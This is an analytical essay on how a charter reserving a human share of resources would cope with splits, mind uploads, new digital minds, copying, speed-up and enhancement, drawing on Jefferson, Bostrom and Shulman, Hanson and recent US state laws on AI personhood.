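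On the Russian model, one of the two societies would continue humanity and keep the whole 10%, and the other would have to negotiate for any resources. This would probably lead to a dispute unless the other society agreed in advance. On the Czechoslovak model, neither society would be the original party. They would divide the share by population, so the 5 billion uploads would hold 6.25% of all resources and the 3 billion biological people 3.75%. Each person would still have the same one eighty-billionth. The two societies would also need a new amendment rule, because the uploads could otherwise always outvote the biological society.

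Another advantage of the Czechoslovak model is that both successors keep the old promises. Under a 1978 convention that few states have joined, a treaty that covered the whole of a state normally continues for each new state when the old one breaks up. Aristotle also separated a state's identity from its obligations. He concluded that its identity lies chiefly in its constitution, but called it "quite another question" whether a state should keep its engagements when the form of government changes. If the charter's makers promised new digital minds anything, both societies could owe it to them even if neither was the party that made the promise.

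The comparison has limits. Successor states usually keep the land and buildings on their own territory, but the uploads' computers might be spread across the biological society's cities. More importantly, there were more than 150 other states to accept Russia's claim and reject Serbia's. If humanity splits, there will be no other humans to judge between the halves. New digital minds could judge, but they would have a strong incentive to recognise whichever society offered them better terms, or to recognise neither and declare that the charter had lapsed.

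### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), argues that the commitment should lapse anyway. His premise is that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces while they are alive. If the dead could burden the land for ever, it would belong to them instead.

He knows that an heir often has to pay a dead man's debts, but he thinks this is only because both men belonged to a society whose law required it. No one has the authority to make such a law for two successive generations, so he compares them to independent nations. This is a serious objection to treating uploads as heirs to the charter. A court in an existing legal system could make uploads accept the charter's burdens along with their shares, but if a whole generation of uploads replaced humanity, no court would have authority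 over both.

To find out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagines people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. On the first day they can take on a debt for 34 years, a year later for 33, and so on. Real generations overlap, so he proposes that a law should last until most of the adults who were alive at its adoption are dead. He estimates this from a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon:

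1. Suppose that 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table.
2. The population then stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21.
3. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, or about 19 years.

Thomas Jefferson concludes that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces one for longer is using force without right.

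The term is short because people died young. Dividing Jefferson's population by its yearly births gives a life expectancy at birth of less than 26 years. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and adults' ages were spread evenly between 21 and 80, half of those adults would be dead after 29.5 years.

Uploading could make the term much longer or much shorter. Suppose that a fixed percentage of the makers who are still biological are destructively scanned each year, and that uploads never die. The figures below show how long the charter would last under the same simple assumptions about age.

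| Makers uploading each year | If uploads are still the makers | If the scan kills the maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 30 years |
| 1% | 35 years | 22 years |
| 2% | 45 years | 17 years |
| 3% | For ever | 14 years |

At an upload rate of 3% a year, about 54% of the makers would upload before they died of old age, so a majority would never be dead if uploaded people count as alive. The threshold for this is just under 2.7% a year. Whether the charter expired within 14 years or never would therefore depend on a philosophical disagreement about scanning that makes no difference to how anyone behaves. After a sudden mass upload, the same disagreement would decide whether the charter lapsed at once or became permanent.

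If a charter's makers never die, making it permanent doesn't obviously violate Jefferson's principle, since they would still be among the living. Critics of old constitutions often complain about what Rothwell calls the "dead hand of the past", but these makers would be alive and still voting. However, Jefferson's rule doesn't distinguish between half of the original adults dying and newcomers becoming half of all living adults. In a population of constant size, these normally happen at the same time. If the makers never die, newcomers can outnumber them while every maker is still alive.

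Suppose that all 8 billion people who made the charter eventually upload, that people go on having about 130 million children a year, and that the newcomers don't die either. It would take nearly 62 years for 8 billion newcomers to be born and another 21 for the last of them to grow up, so the makers would have a majority of adult votes for about 83 years. If a law gets its authority from consent, the charter should need fresh approval after that, even if none of its makers has died. If the makers' survival is enough to keep the charter in force, newcomers may have to live under it for ever.

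Jefferson argues that laws should expire even though the living can repeal those they dislike, because unequal representation, factions and bribery make repeal much harder than letting a law expire. Newcomers under the charter would face a further obstacle, because they could not win a vote without the makers' help.

Madison thought that fixed expiry dates would do more harm than good. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to renew the old laws would fight those who wanted new ones. A fixed date would be especially dangerous for the human share, because new digital minds would know years in advance when it was up for renewal. Madison also thought that the living owe something for improvements the dead made, and for debts taken on to protect them, such as the cost of repelling a conquest. He asked only that they not owe more than they received. By that test,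 people who inherit a tenth of all resources have little reason to object to what they owe.

But Madison argued that inherited laws bind people who never voted for them because those people tacitly assent. He thought their assent could be inferred when nobody expressly dissented. During the charter's first 83 years, newcomers' silence would be poor evidence of assent, because they would know that the makers could outvote them.

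## Who counts as human under each way of drawing the line?

Some newcomers may not be human children. Suppose two uploads in Lisbon bring up a new digital mind, Mira, as their daughter. She learns to talk from them, plays with the neighbours' children, and at eighteen applies for a share of the 10% of all resources that the model charter reserves for humans. The charter doesn't define "human", so an official has to decide whether Mira is one.

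The official could ask what species she belongs to, what her mind runs on, whether she comes from a human person, what her mind can do, or whether her name is in an official register. For most people alive today, all five questions have the same answer. They can have different answers for Mira and for five other beings:

- Implant: a woman whose implant does a third of her thinking.
- Replaced brain: a man whose surgeons have replaced all his neurons, a few at a time, while his body stayed alive.
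- Upload: Ana after a destructive scan.
- Modified upload: Ana's upload after engineers have swapped most of it for AI components.
- Replica: a language model trained on Ana's letters and messages.
- Mira.

The table assumes that the uploads and Mira are conscious. It also assumes a register that starts with everyone alive on the day of adoption, adds the children of people on it, and removes the dead.

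| | Human species | Biological brain | Comes from a human person | Human mental capacities | On the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replaced brain | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he counts as dead |
| Upload | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Modified upload | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Replica | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
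| Mira | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

### The disputed entries

A species is roughly a population of organisms that share ancestors and can breed with one another, so a mind without a body is not part of one. The man with the replaced brain still has a heartbeat and human cells, and on the biological view of identity he is the same animal as before. But American law generally treats people as dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped, even if a ventilator keeps the body going. Because none of his own neurons is left, a lawyer could argue that his brain's functions have stopped. A lawyer could also argue that they continue in the new parts, and a judge would be very unlikely to declare a man dead while he was conscious and able to object.

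The woman with the implant still has about 86 billion neurons, so her brain is as biological as anyone's if officials count cells. If they measure how much of her thinking the implant does, a third of her mind is a machine, and a software update could raise that to two thirds overnight. Whichever measure they choose, the biological criterion still tracks something the charter's makers would care about, because bodies need food, land and clean air, while minds on computers mostly don't.

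Ana's upload comes from Ana. The replica does too in a looser sense, because it would not exist without her letters. But if letters were enough, nearly every present-day language model would qualify, because companies train them on text that people wrote. Officials could require a copy of someone's brain, but that would exclude babies, whom the charter surely covers. The criterion therefore has to accept scanning and pregnancy while rejecting training and upbringing. Perhaps the difference is that a scan passes on the structure of a brain and a pregnancy passes on genes, both part of what makes a human being work, while Mira received only what parents can teach. Her parents may reply that they taught her most of what makes her their daughter.

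The modified upload is harder to classify. Suppose that a tenth of it still comes from Ana. Elsewhere, engineers start with a new AI system and add material from Ana's scan until that material makes up a tenth of the whole. The two minds could be identical. An official who goes by origin might still call the first a much-altered human and the second an AI system with some human parts, but no examination of the minds could show which was which.

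Mira would easily pass a test of mental capacities, but the test would exclude people the makers certainly meant to protect. A newborn can't plan, and a man with advanced dementia may not know his own name. If officials lowered the standard until both passed, many animals would pass too. The replica might converse well without having any experiences, so officials would need a test for consciousness, which nobody has. Lawmakers also don't seem to want this criterion. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article comparing AI with embryos, notes that Utah's abortion law suggests embryos are people, and an early embryo has no mental capacities.

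A register makes it quick to check who counts as human, but someone still has to decide whom to add and remove. In 2013 Donald Miller asked an Ohio court to cancel a 1994 ruling that had declared him dead after he disappeared. He appeared in court in person, but Ohio allowed only three years to reverse such a ruling, so he remained legally dead. Ana's upload could easily end up in the same position. The scan kills her body, a doctor certifies the death, and a clerk removes her name from the register. Her will takes effect and her marriage ends before anyone has considered whether an upload is human.

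### Two principles against discrimination

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* contains two principles about moral status, which a being has if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake. Bostrom and Shulman offer them tentatively, to protect digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste:

- Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination: two beings have the same moral status if they match in functionality and conscious experience and differ only in the substrate that implements them.
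- Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination: two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience also have the same moral status if the only difference between them is how they came into existence.

Bostrom and Shulman allow two possible exceptions to the principle about substrate. The first is Mary Anne Warren's view that a being with modest capacities can gain moral status from its relationships with beings of higher status, as babies and pets do. The second is Shelly Kagan's view that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that created the human came close to producing someone with typical faculties. Kagan's view concerns how a being came about, so it fits better as an exception to the principle about ontogeny.

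Neither exception helps an upload much. On Warren's view, relationships can give a being a higher status than its capacities alone would, but a good upload already has all the capacities of the woman who was scanned. Kagan's view could help a badly damaged upload, since its scan might have come close to producing a full human mind. But the same argument would apply to an AI system whose training narrowly failed to produce such a mind.

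Suppose engineers train a new digital mind, the twin, that happens to match Ana's upload in every memory and habit. The upload and the twin differ only in how they came into existence, so they have the same moral status. If Ana's brain just before the scan had the same functionality and experience as the upload, she had that status too. Officials who give the upload a share and the twin nothing can't justify this by what either of them runs on or how it came into existence.

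Real cases would match less exactly. Mira has her own memories, so strictly the principles don't cover her and Ana's upload. But people don't think a childhood in Lisbon gives one human a higher moral status than a childhood in Osaka, and it is unclear why such a difference should matter for digital minds. A digital mind might have a higher moral status than any human, but that possibility would not be a reason to rank the upload above its twin.

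Some legislators would reject this approach. Thaddeus Claggett, who wants Ohio to deny AI systems legal personhood, told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Bostrom and Shulman could agree with him about the donkey, because their principles concern how much a being matters, and a talking donkey might matter a great deal without being human. So an official could consistently rule that Mira isn't human and hold that she matters as much as Ana, but would then need some other reason to give Mira less.

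### A promise, a relationship or prior possession

Equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of two patients who matter equally. Doctors may give a life-saving treatment to the younger one because she will benefit from it for longer. They also mention promises and the special duties parents have to their own children.

A promise could distinguish the upload from its twin. The makers of the charter promised one another equal shares. Nobody promised the twin anything, and its vivid memory of casting a vote is false. The promise helps the upload only if it is Ana or has inherited her claim, and under some theories of personal survival neither is true. But if the promise covered only the makers, it also gives nothing to a baby born a century later. If it covered their descendants too, the makers could equally well have included children like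 Mira.

Promises also can't cancel what people owe to outsiders. Two brothers may promise to leave each other the family farm, but a neighbour who has a right of way across it keeps that right. Similarly, if Mira is entitled to a decent minimum because she is a person who needs it, the makers can't take that away by promising everything to each other. The promise is a good reason to give Ana's upload its share, but not a good reason to leave Mira with nothing.

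Relationships are an even less reliable basis for a public rule. Ana's husband has reasons to help Ana's upload that he doesn't have to help the twin. But an official who gave her own relatives the largest shares would be corrupt, so the state can't simply adopt the husband's reasons. Relationships also fail to separate humans from digital minds, since Mira has two parents, a school and a street full of friends, while a biological hermit may have nobody. Even if all humans belong to one community and communities may look after their own members first, as a defender could argue, Mira grew up in that community, and excluding her would need a separate reason.

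Prior possession is more promising. Ana held her share before the twin existed, and most people think a family who have lived in a house for decades should not lose it to a newcomer who would enjoy it more. Such a rule lets people plan, and it protects Ana's property even if the upload is merely her heir.

But an argument from prior possession protects only what somebody already has. The charter's tenth also includes whatever people find later, such as undiscovered asteroids, which nobody has ever possessed. A newborn human has no prior possessions, while a digital mind that had worked and saved for fifty years might have many. If the law prevents new digital minds from owning anything, it causes their lack of property, so that lack can't justify the law.

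Bostrom and Shulman also accept practical reasons for unequal laws. A state might limit the political power of minds that someone mass-produced illegally, or regulate how digital minds reproduce because they are so easy to copy. These are good reasons to treat Mira differently from a biological child, but they apply equally to Ana's upload, which is just as easy to copy.

Together, these grounds can justify letting particular people keep what they had or what others promised them, but not a standing preference for every upload over every new digital mind.

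### Vague lines and useless ones

A settlement could use the word "human" even though it is vague, because laws often use vague boundaries successfully. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes mature, yet most countries treat people as adults at 18. The age is 19 in Alabama and 21 in Mississippi, and it would be hard to prove that any of these ages is correct.

A voting age of 18 still works, in part because ten-year-olds and forty-year-olds are far from the cutoff. People broadly agree that age is a reasonable sign of maturity, a birth certificate usually settles how old someone is, and nobody can reach 18 early. A slightly misplaced cutoff also does little harm, because a girl who turns 18 the day after an election can vote in the next one.

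A legislature could treat gradual replacement in a similar way by deciding that a person stops being human when half of her brain is artificial. If surgeons replaced a hundredth each month, she would reach the line after 50 months. The exact month would be arbitrary, but officials could apply the rule. The rule would be harder to defend than the age of majority, because a patient who crossed the line would lose her share permanently, and a well-advised patient would stop at 49% to keep it.

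Uploads raise a different problem. Ana's upload clearly has no human body, runs on a computer and comes from a human person, but people would disagree about which of these facts should count. Similarly, if half of a country's citizens thought adulthood depended on age and the other half thought it depended on height, measuring everyone to the nearest millimetre would not settle who counts as an adult.

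Even this sort of disagreement does little damage while it affects few people. Suppose the status of 80 million people is in dispute, which is 1% of the charter's original 8 billion. If the undisputed voters favour one side by more than 80 million, the result is the same whether or not the others count. But if most people had uploaded, even a unanimous vote among the undisputed voters couldn't settle the result. The charter's undefined word would therefore be good enough at adoption but might become useless as more people upload.

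### Would an upload count as AI under existing state laws?

Several American states have already drawn a line in law, though they did not have uploads in mind. AI Frontiers counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House passed another bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but Oklahoma is not among the four states AI Frontiers listed in September. No court has ruled on an upload, so the last column of this table is interpretation.

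| State | Status | Wording that matters most | Would it cover an upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | "artificial intelligence", "inanimate objects" | Unclear |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" | Unclear, but the upload would also have to be a "human being" |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" | Unclear, but probably |
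| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | "a software program", "any type of machine" | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill | "any software, machine, or system" that can simulate humanlike thinking | Almost certainly |

Idaho Statutes' *Personhood Status* provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" but doesn't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for Ana's upload could argue that its intelligence isn't artificial, because it developed naturally over Ana's childhood and only the hardware is new. The lawyer could also argue that the upload isn't asking to be granted personhood, since Idaho recognised Ana as a person at birth. The state would answer that Ana is dead and that the applicant is a program. The same section preserves the status of corporations and municipalities that the state already recognised, but it has no such provision for people who become digital, presumably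 because legislators didn't consider them.

Utah's law leaves less room for the argument about grants, because it also forbids officials to "recognize" legal personhood in the things it lists. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, which seems to exclude an upload, but the definition matters only for the last item on the list. That item covers any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. Biologists use domains to classify living things, and an upload belongs to none of them, so the item would not apply to it. The upload would lose its personhood only if it counted as artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, and the chapter defines neither.

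The Utah chapter is also a rare attempt at precommitment. Its definition of a governmental entity includes the courts and the Legislature itself, so the legislators have forbidden themselves to recognise AI as a person. The ban binds them very weakly because they can repeal it, but it binds the courts more tightly. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers. The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was pending.

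North Dakota shows why nobody should read these laws too literally. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* allows a "person" to be an individual or an organisation, but not artificial intelligence, an inanimate object or "an animal". The section of the state code that the bill amended, *Other general definitions*, defines an individual as a human being. Human beings are animals, so a strictly biological reading would exclude every individual from being a person. Judges would reject that reading and ask what the legislators were trying to do, and they would have to ask the same question about an upload.

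Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, examines the aims of the sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws. Idaho's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's said that his bill identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it." Neither was worried about people being uploaded after death. Liebman also notes that North Dakota's law, unlike the other two, only defines a word for use in statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood.

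The sponsors of Tennessee's bill were thinking specifically about AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) quotes one of them, Senator Mark Pody, who wanted a line between "man-made systems, artificial intelligence, and God-created life". An upload falls on both sides of that line, because it is a man-made copy of what Pody would call God-created life. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849* would also have defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. The enacted version, summarised in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), is simpler and excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person". An upload is software running on hardware, so its lawyer could establish that it is a person only by persuading a judge that the legislature intended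 a narrower exclusion than the one it wrote.

The strictest definition is in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. The bill would classify any software, machine or system as AI if it can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produces its outputs by computational methods. Ana's lawyer could argue that an emulation really thinks, so it isn't simulating thought. But the bill would also declare that no AI system is conscious, so if a court found that the upload was AI, evidence of its experiences would be irrelevant.

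Under the bill, Ana's upload could not own her house, marry her husband again or sit on a company's board. Any money it earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, which might be the company that ran the scan. No one could sue the upload either. If Ana had defrauded people, they could not recover anything from the upload she had become, even though the bill is meant to stop people from using AI to avoid liability.

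A state can define "person" for its own code, but it can't decide who is a person under the US Constitution, and an upload denied its property would certainly argue that it was one. On what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, including nonhumans such as corporations and ships. According to AI Frontiers, the enacted laws don't address whether someone who isn't a person can run a corporation. Ana's upload might therefore manage a company in Utah that owned her house, though the company could not vote or marry for her.

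A rival theory that Liebman describes treats personhood as a bundle of particular rights and duties. It suits the charter better, because it would let officials decide separately whether the upload can hold a share, vote on amendments and be held liable for Ana's debts. The existing laws instead attach all these consequences to the word "person", and most of them don't define the terms used to determine who qualifies.

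### Implants and the law

A merged person would remain a person under all these laws, since nothing in them suggests that wearing a device turns someone into an AI. The difficulty is how the law treats the device. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. In 2017, an Ohio judge allowed prosecutors to use data from a man's pacemaker as evidence that he had burned down his own house. The police had obtained the data with a warrant, as they could have obtained his letters.

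That seems reasonable for a pacemaker. But suppose the woman with the implant keeps a third of her memories in it. Police with a warrant could copy those memories, but they could learn the ones in her neurons only if she chose to talk. She remembers both kinds in the same way and may not know which are which. A line between biological and digital would divide her mind, even though every official agreed that she was human.

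Ohio's bill could divide her work as well as her memories. It would attribute anything an AI system generates to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If she invents a new battery and a third of the thinking took place in the implant, she has a claim as its operator. But the manufacturer developed it and a hospital deployed it, so they could claim part of her invention too. A judge would probably reject their claims, as judges do when an engineer has used somebody else's design software. But the implant, unlike design software, holds her childhood memories, and the comparison becomes less convincing as the implant takes over more of her mind.

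## What happens to the human share when people can be copied, sped up or enhanced?

If officials accept that uploads are human, the model charter gives each upload one vote and an equal part of the reserved 10%, the same as everyone else. This works as long as each person is in only one place at a time, but an upload can run in several places at once.

### Ten billion new voters

If one million people upload and each upload runs as 10,000 instances (separate running copies), there will be 10 billion instances and 7.999 billion biological humans. If officials count every instance as a human, the instances will cast 55.6% of the votes and can amend the charter whenever they agree. Even if they don't amend it, they will receive 5.6% of all resources, and the biological humans' share will fall from nearly 10% to 4.4%.

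Officials could instead count each lineage once, where a lineage is an original person and all the uploads and copies descended from them. The same million people then have 0.0125% of the votes. A third option is to exclude uploads altogether. The table compares these rules in two situations.

| Rule | A million upload, 10,000 instances each: uploads' votes | Biological humans' part of all resources | 90% upload, one instance each: uploads' votes | Biological humans' part of all resources |
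|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every instance | 55.6% | 4.4% | 90% | 1% |
| Count every lineage once | 0.0125% | almost 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Exclude uploads | none | 10% | none | 10% |

A million uploads have a majority once each has 8,000 instances, which takes 13 doublings from one instance each. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that the economy of a world run by brain emulations might double every few weeks. If the number of instances doubled every four weeks, the uploads would have a majority in a year.

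This could not happen with the first uploads, because they would cost too much. The lowest estimate in the memo on emulation and AGI was about $175 million a year for each running mind. At that price, running 10 billion instances would cost more than 10,000 times what the world economy now produces in a year. The danger comes later, when running a mind is cheap, and by then the rules for counting people may be old and hard to change.

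### How far a share could fall

If the human share is divided equally among instances, an uploaded woman who starts a second instance of herself doubles her lineage's share. Everyone else loses about one eight-billionth of theirs, too little to notice. But every upload has the same incentive to copy. If all 8 billion people uploaded and made one copy each, every lineage would have its original share and two minds to support. If some people stayed biological, they could not copy themselves, and their share would shrink as uploads multiplied.

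People can gain by copying themselves to collect more shares until a share no longer covers the cost of running another copy. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, keeping a human alive takes 120 times as much energy as running a digital mind. If copying continued until a share barely supported a digital mind, the same share would support a biological human for three days a year. She might have savings or other income, but the charter would no longer protect her.

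One answer is to give biological people more. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many countries pay disabled people extra benefits, and few people call this unfair discrimination. If humans need more to survive, it is probably acceptable for a state to pay them more. Suppose officials gave each biological human 120 times as much as each instance. The 10 billion instances would then take only about 1% of the reserve. But after seven more doublings, or 28 weeks at the same pace, they would take more than half. From the start, they would also have enough votes to abolish the higher rate.

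The same post accuses Shulman and Bostrom of conflating two claims, that digital minds will be numerous and that each will turn resources into well-being more efficiently than a human does. The charter's equal shares address only the second claim. They prevent one extraordinarily efficient mind from claiming more than others, but they don't limit how much a large number of ordinary minds can claim together.

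### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains why a few people might want far more than 10,000 copies of themselves. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to lend a copy the money for its own computer and body. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still earn enough to find life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy.

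Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall to the lowest that any such upload will accept. There are more lawyers than ever, but many of the others lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one woman. Copies could also borrow money to learn other trades. Lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and the earliest uploads would have the most experience. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might do almost all the jobs.

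If the 10 billion instances came from 36 people instead of a million, each of the 36 would have about 278 million copies. The 36 and their copies would still have 55.6% of the votes if officials counted instances, but only 36 votes out of 8 billion if officials counted lineages.

Hanson doesn't think the other people have to end up poor. Wages would fall but total wealth would rise, so someone with varied investments could stop working and still get richer. He would rather tax uploads and copies than ban them, though he admits in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. The human share would have the same problem under a lineage rule, because one biological human would receive as much from the reserve as 278 million working copies of the lawyer combined.

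The choice between counting instances and counting lineages also determines whether biological humans benefit from the growth Hanson predicts. Suppose total resources grow tenfold and the number of instances and humans grows a hundredfold, while the number of lineages stays the same. Each share would fall to a tenth of its original value if officials count instances, but would grow tenfold if they count lineages. Hanson expects the descendants of people who don't copy themselves to form "a rich but marginalized lineage", but they might not be rich if officials count instances.

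Econlib (2016) complained that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* was not very rigorous even if one accepts its premise. The premise is a bigger problem here, because Hanson's 1994 essay assumes that uploads come before human-level AI, and the reverse now looks much more likely. If AI systems drafted contracts more cheaply than the lawyer's copies could, nobody would lend her money to make the copies. The copying problem can remain even if Hanson's economics is wrong, because a charter that paid every instance a share would finance copies that no employer wanted.

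### One vote among many copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same powers. If humans could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, for example by requiring parents to put up enough money to raise the child. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One method they mention is to make people share their voting power with their copies, so a person and 9,999 copies would each have a ten-thousandth of a vote.

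This seems fair if Ana chose to make the copies. But Hanson warns that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into slave labour. If thieves made a million copies of Ana, her vote would shrink to about a millionth of its value. Her political opponents could disenfranchise her in the same way. If the law gave illegal copies less political power, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, Ana's vote would be safer, but her enslaved copies would be even less able to help themselves.

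Sharing votes among copies also doesn't limit uploads' share of the vote when many people upload once each. If 90% of people do, uploads have 90% of the votes whether officials count instances or lineages.

### Leaving uploads out

If the charter excludes uploads and 90% of people upload, the remaining 0.8 billion hold the whole reserve. Each of their shares is ten times as large as before, while 7.2 billion people, most of them the charter's makers, lose its protection. (If the upload is a new person, as some theories hold, the maker has lost rather more than that.)

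Whenever somebody uploads, each remaining biological human gets a larger share, and the last one would own a tenth of everything. But a smaller group would also be an easier target for an AI that wanted the reserve. If the number of biological humans fell from 8 billion to 800 million, the AI would have to persuade only 400,000,001 people to vote for an amendment, instead of 4,000,000,001.

People who intended to upload could avoid this by amending the charter before they were scanned, while they still had a majority. If they uploaded first, they would have to ask the biological voters to let them back in, and each of those voters would lose nine tenths of her share by agreeing.

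### A commitment that lasts 50,000 years

Uploads could also think faster than brains. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, if they had enough hardware. For an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year commitment would last 50,000 subjective years, roughly ten times as long as recorded history.

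| Speed compared with a human | A 50-year commitment lasts | A week's debate before a vote lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 250 years | 5 weeks |
| 260 times | 13,000 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | 50,000 years | 19 years |
| 1 million times | 50 million years | 19,000 years |

The memo on emulation expected early uploads to run at no more than about five times human speed. Hanson calculates that a humanlike body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than ours, and he imagines such people living under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day.

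If a person's old promises weaken as she changes, speeding her up could weaken them very quickly. At 1,000 times human speed, she would go through forty years of change in about two weeks. Hanson wonders whether a mind would wear out after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, perhaps going mad or losing the ability to learn. A lineage might then have to keep restarting from an old backup. When Ana votes in the charter's fiftieth year, she might remember adopting it a week earlier, or she might have lived thousands of years since.

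A lineage rule also doesn't fully account for speed. Doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice as much hardware, at least until it is well above human speed. So someone who could afford to run 1,000 ordinary instances could instead run one at 1,000 times human speed. That instance would have only one vote, but it could do 19 subjective years of preparation during a one-week campaign.

The fast upload might also want a larger share. Shulman and Bostrom say that the benefit of extra life should be measured in subjective time rather than clock time. If officials divided the reserve by subjective years lived, eight million uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would claim half of it, though they would be only a thousandth of the population. The charter rules this out because it requires equal shares. The uploads might object that this rule favors the slower people who made it, and that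 a vote one year away would be 1,000 subjective years away for them.

### Crossing the line, or pretending to

Any rule about who counts gives people a reason to be in the group it favors. People gain by uploading and copying themselves if officials count each instance, and by staying biological or hiding that they have uploaded if officials exclude uploads. Hanson expects that some people would upload covertly even under a worldwide ban, perhaps using cryptography to hide.

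People whose scans were harmless could also get around a rule excluding uploads from the human share. They would keep their own shares, and their uploads could earn money for them. The rule would mainly hurt people whose scans destroyed their brains, many of whom might have uploaded because they were dying.

New digital minds would have the most to gain, because the charter reserves nothing for them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, partly to reduce the incentive to make them. The same reasoning applies to passing an AI off as an upload. Suppose everything in the world is worth $800 trillion, so that each human share is worth $10,000, and a convincing fake costs $100 to make. Without penalties, officials would have to catch 99 of every 100 fakes to make the fraud break even. If the world became a thousand times richer and a fake still cost $100,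 they would have to catch 99,999 of every 100,000.

Penalties would help, but perhaps less than they do with humans. Bostrom and Shulman note that punishment does not reliably deter minds designed to sacrifice themselves for a cause, so the law may have to punish their creators.

The fraud is easiest when officials count instances. A fake could claim to be Ana's ten-thousand-and-first copy, and a dishonest Ana could vouch for it in return for part of the money. Under a lineage rule, Ana's other copies would lose money by accepting the fake, so they would have reason to expose it. The fake would then do better to impersonate someone who had disappeared and had no copies to object.

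A new digital mind could also gain influence over the human share without deceiving anyone. It might offer Ana a better memory and a quicker mind if she let it become part of her, and she would still be on the register. If most voters accepted such offers, the charter's 8 billion votes would still officially belong to humans, but AI systems would do much of the thinking behind them.

### Could enhanced people be owed more?

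An enhanced person could seek a larger share without copying herself or disguising what she is. The judge whose gene therapy let her hold an entire body of case law in her head still has a human body, a biological brain and a birth certificate, so she gets one vote and one share under all three rules. To ask for more, she would have to argue that she was entitled to it, perhaps because she now had a higher moral status than other people.

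In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that anyone could have a higher moral status than a person. On the account he favours, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, answer for her actions and hold others to account. Anyone who meets this threshold has full moral status, however well or badly she reasons. Enhancing a person would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" (quoted in Agar, *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, 2012). Buchanan admits that we might be failing to imagine a higher threshold, but he is unconvinced that one exists until somebody can describe it.

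The philosopher Thomas Douglas distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement in a being's abilities raises its status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the levels at a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability, but some people know enough to belong in the advanced class. Perhaps all humans have equal status because everyone's abilities so far have fallen within the same level. If so, we cannot tell from the equality of present humans whether the threshold Buchanan has found is strong or weak.

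In *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, McMahan (2009) asks what enhancement might reveal about why human beings are inviolable. On Agar's account of his argument, nobody is absolutely inviolable, since it may be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Inviolability must then have degrees, and some being could have more of it than we do. To use invented numbers, if saving 1,000 people could justify killing an ordinary person, it might still not justify killing such a being.

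Shelly Kagan's view would affect the division of resources more directly. As Shulman and Bostrom explain it, he thinks a being's interests should count for more if it has higher status, which depends on mental capacities that could exceed the human range. Suppose 1% of the charter's 8 billion humans are enhanced and officials weight their interests a hundredfold. Those 80 million people would count for slightly more than the other 7.92 billion combined. They would have more than half of the total, like the 10 billion instances, but without any copying.

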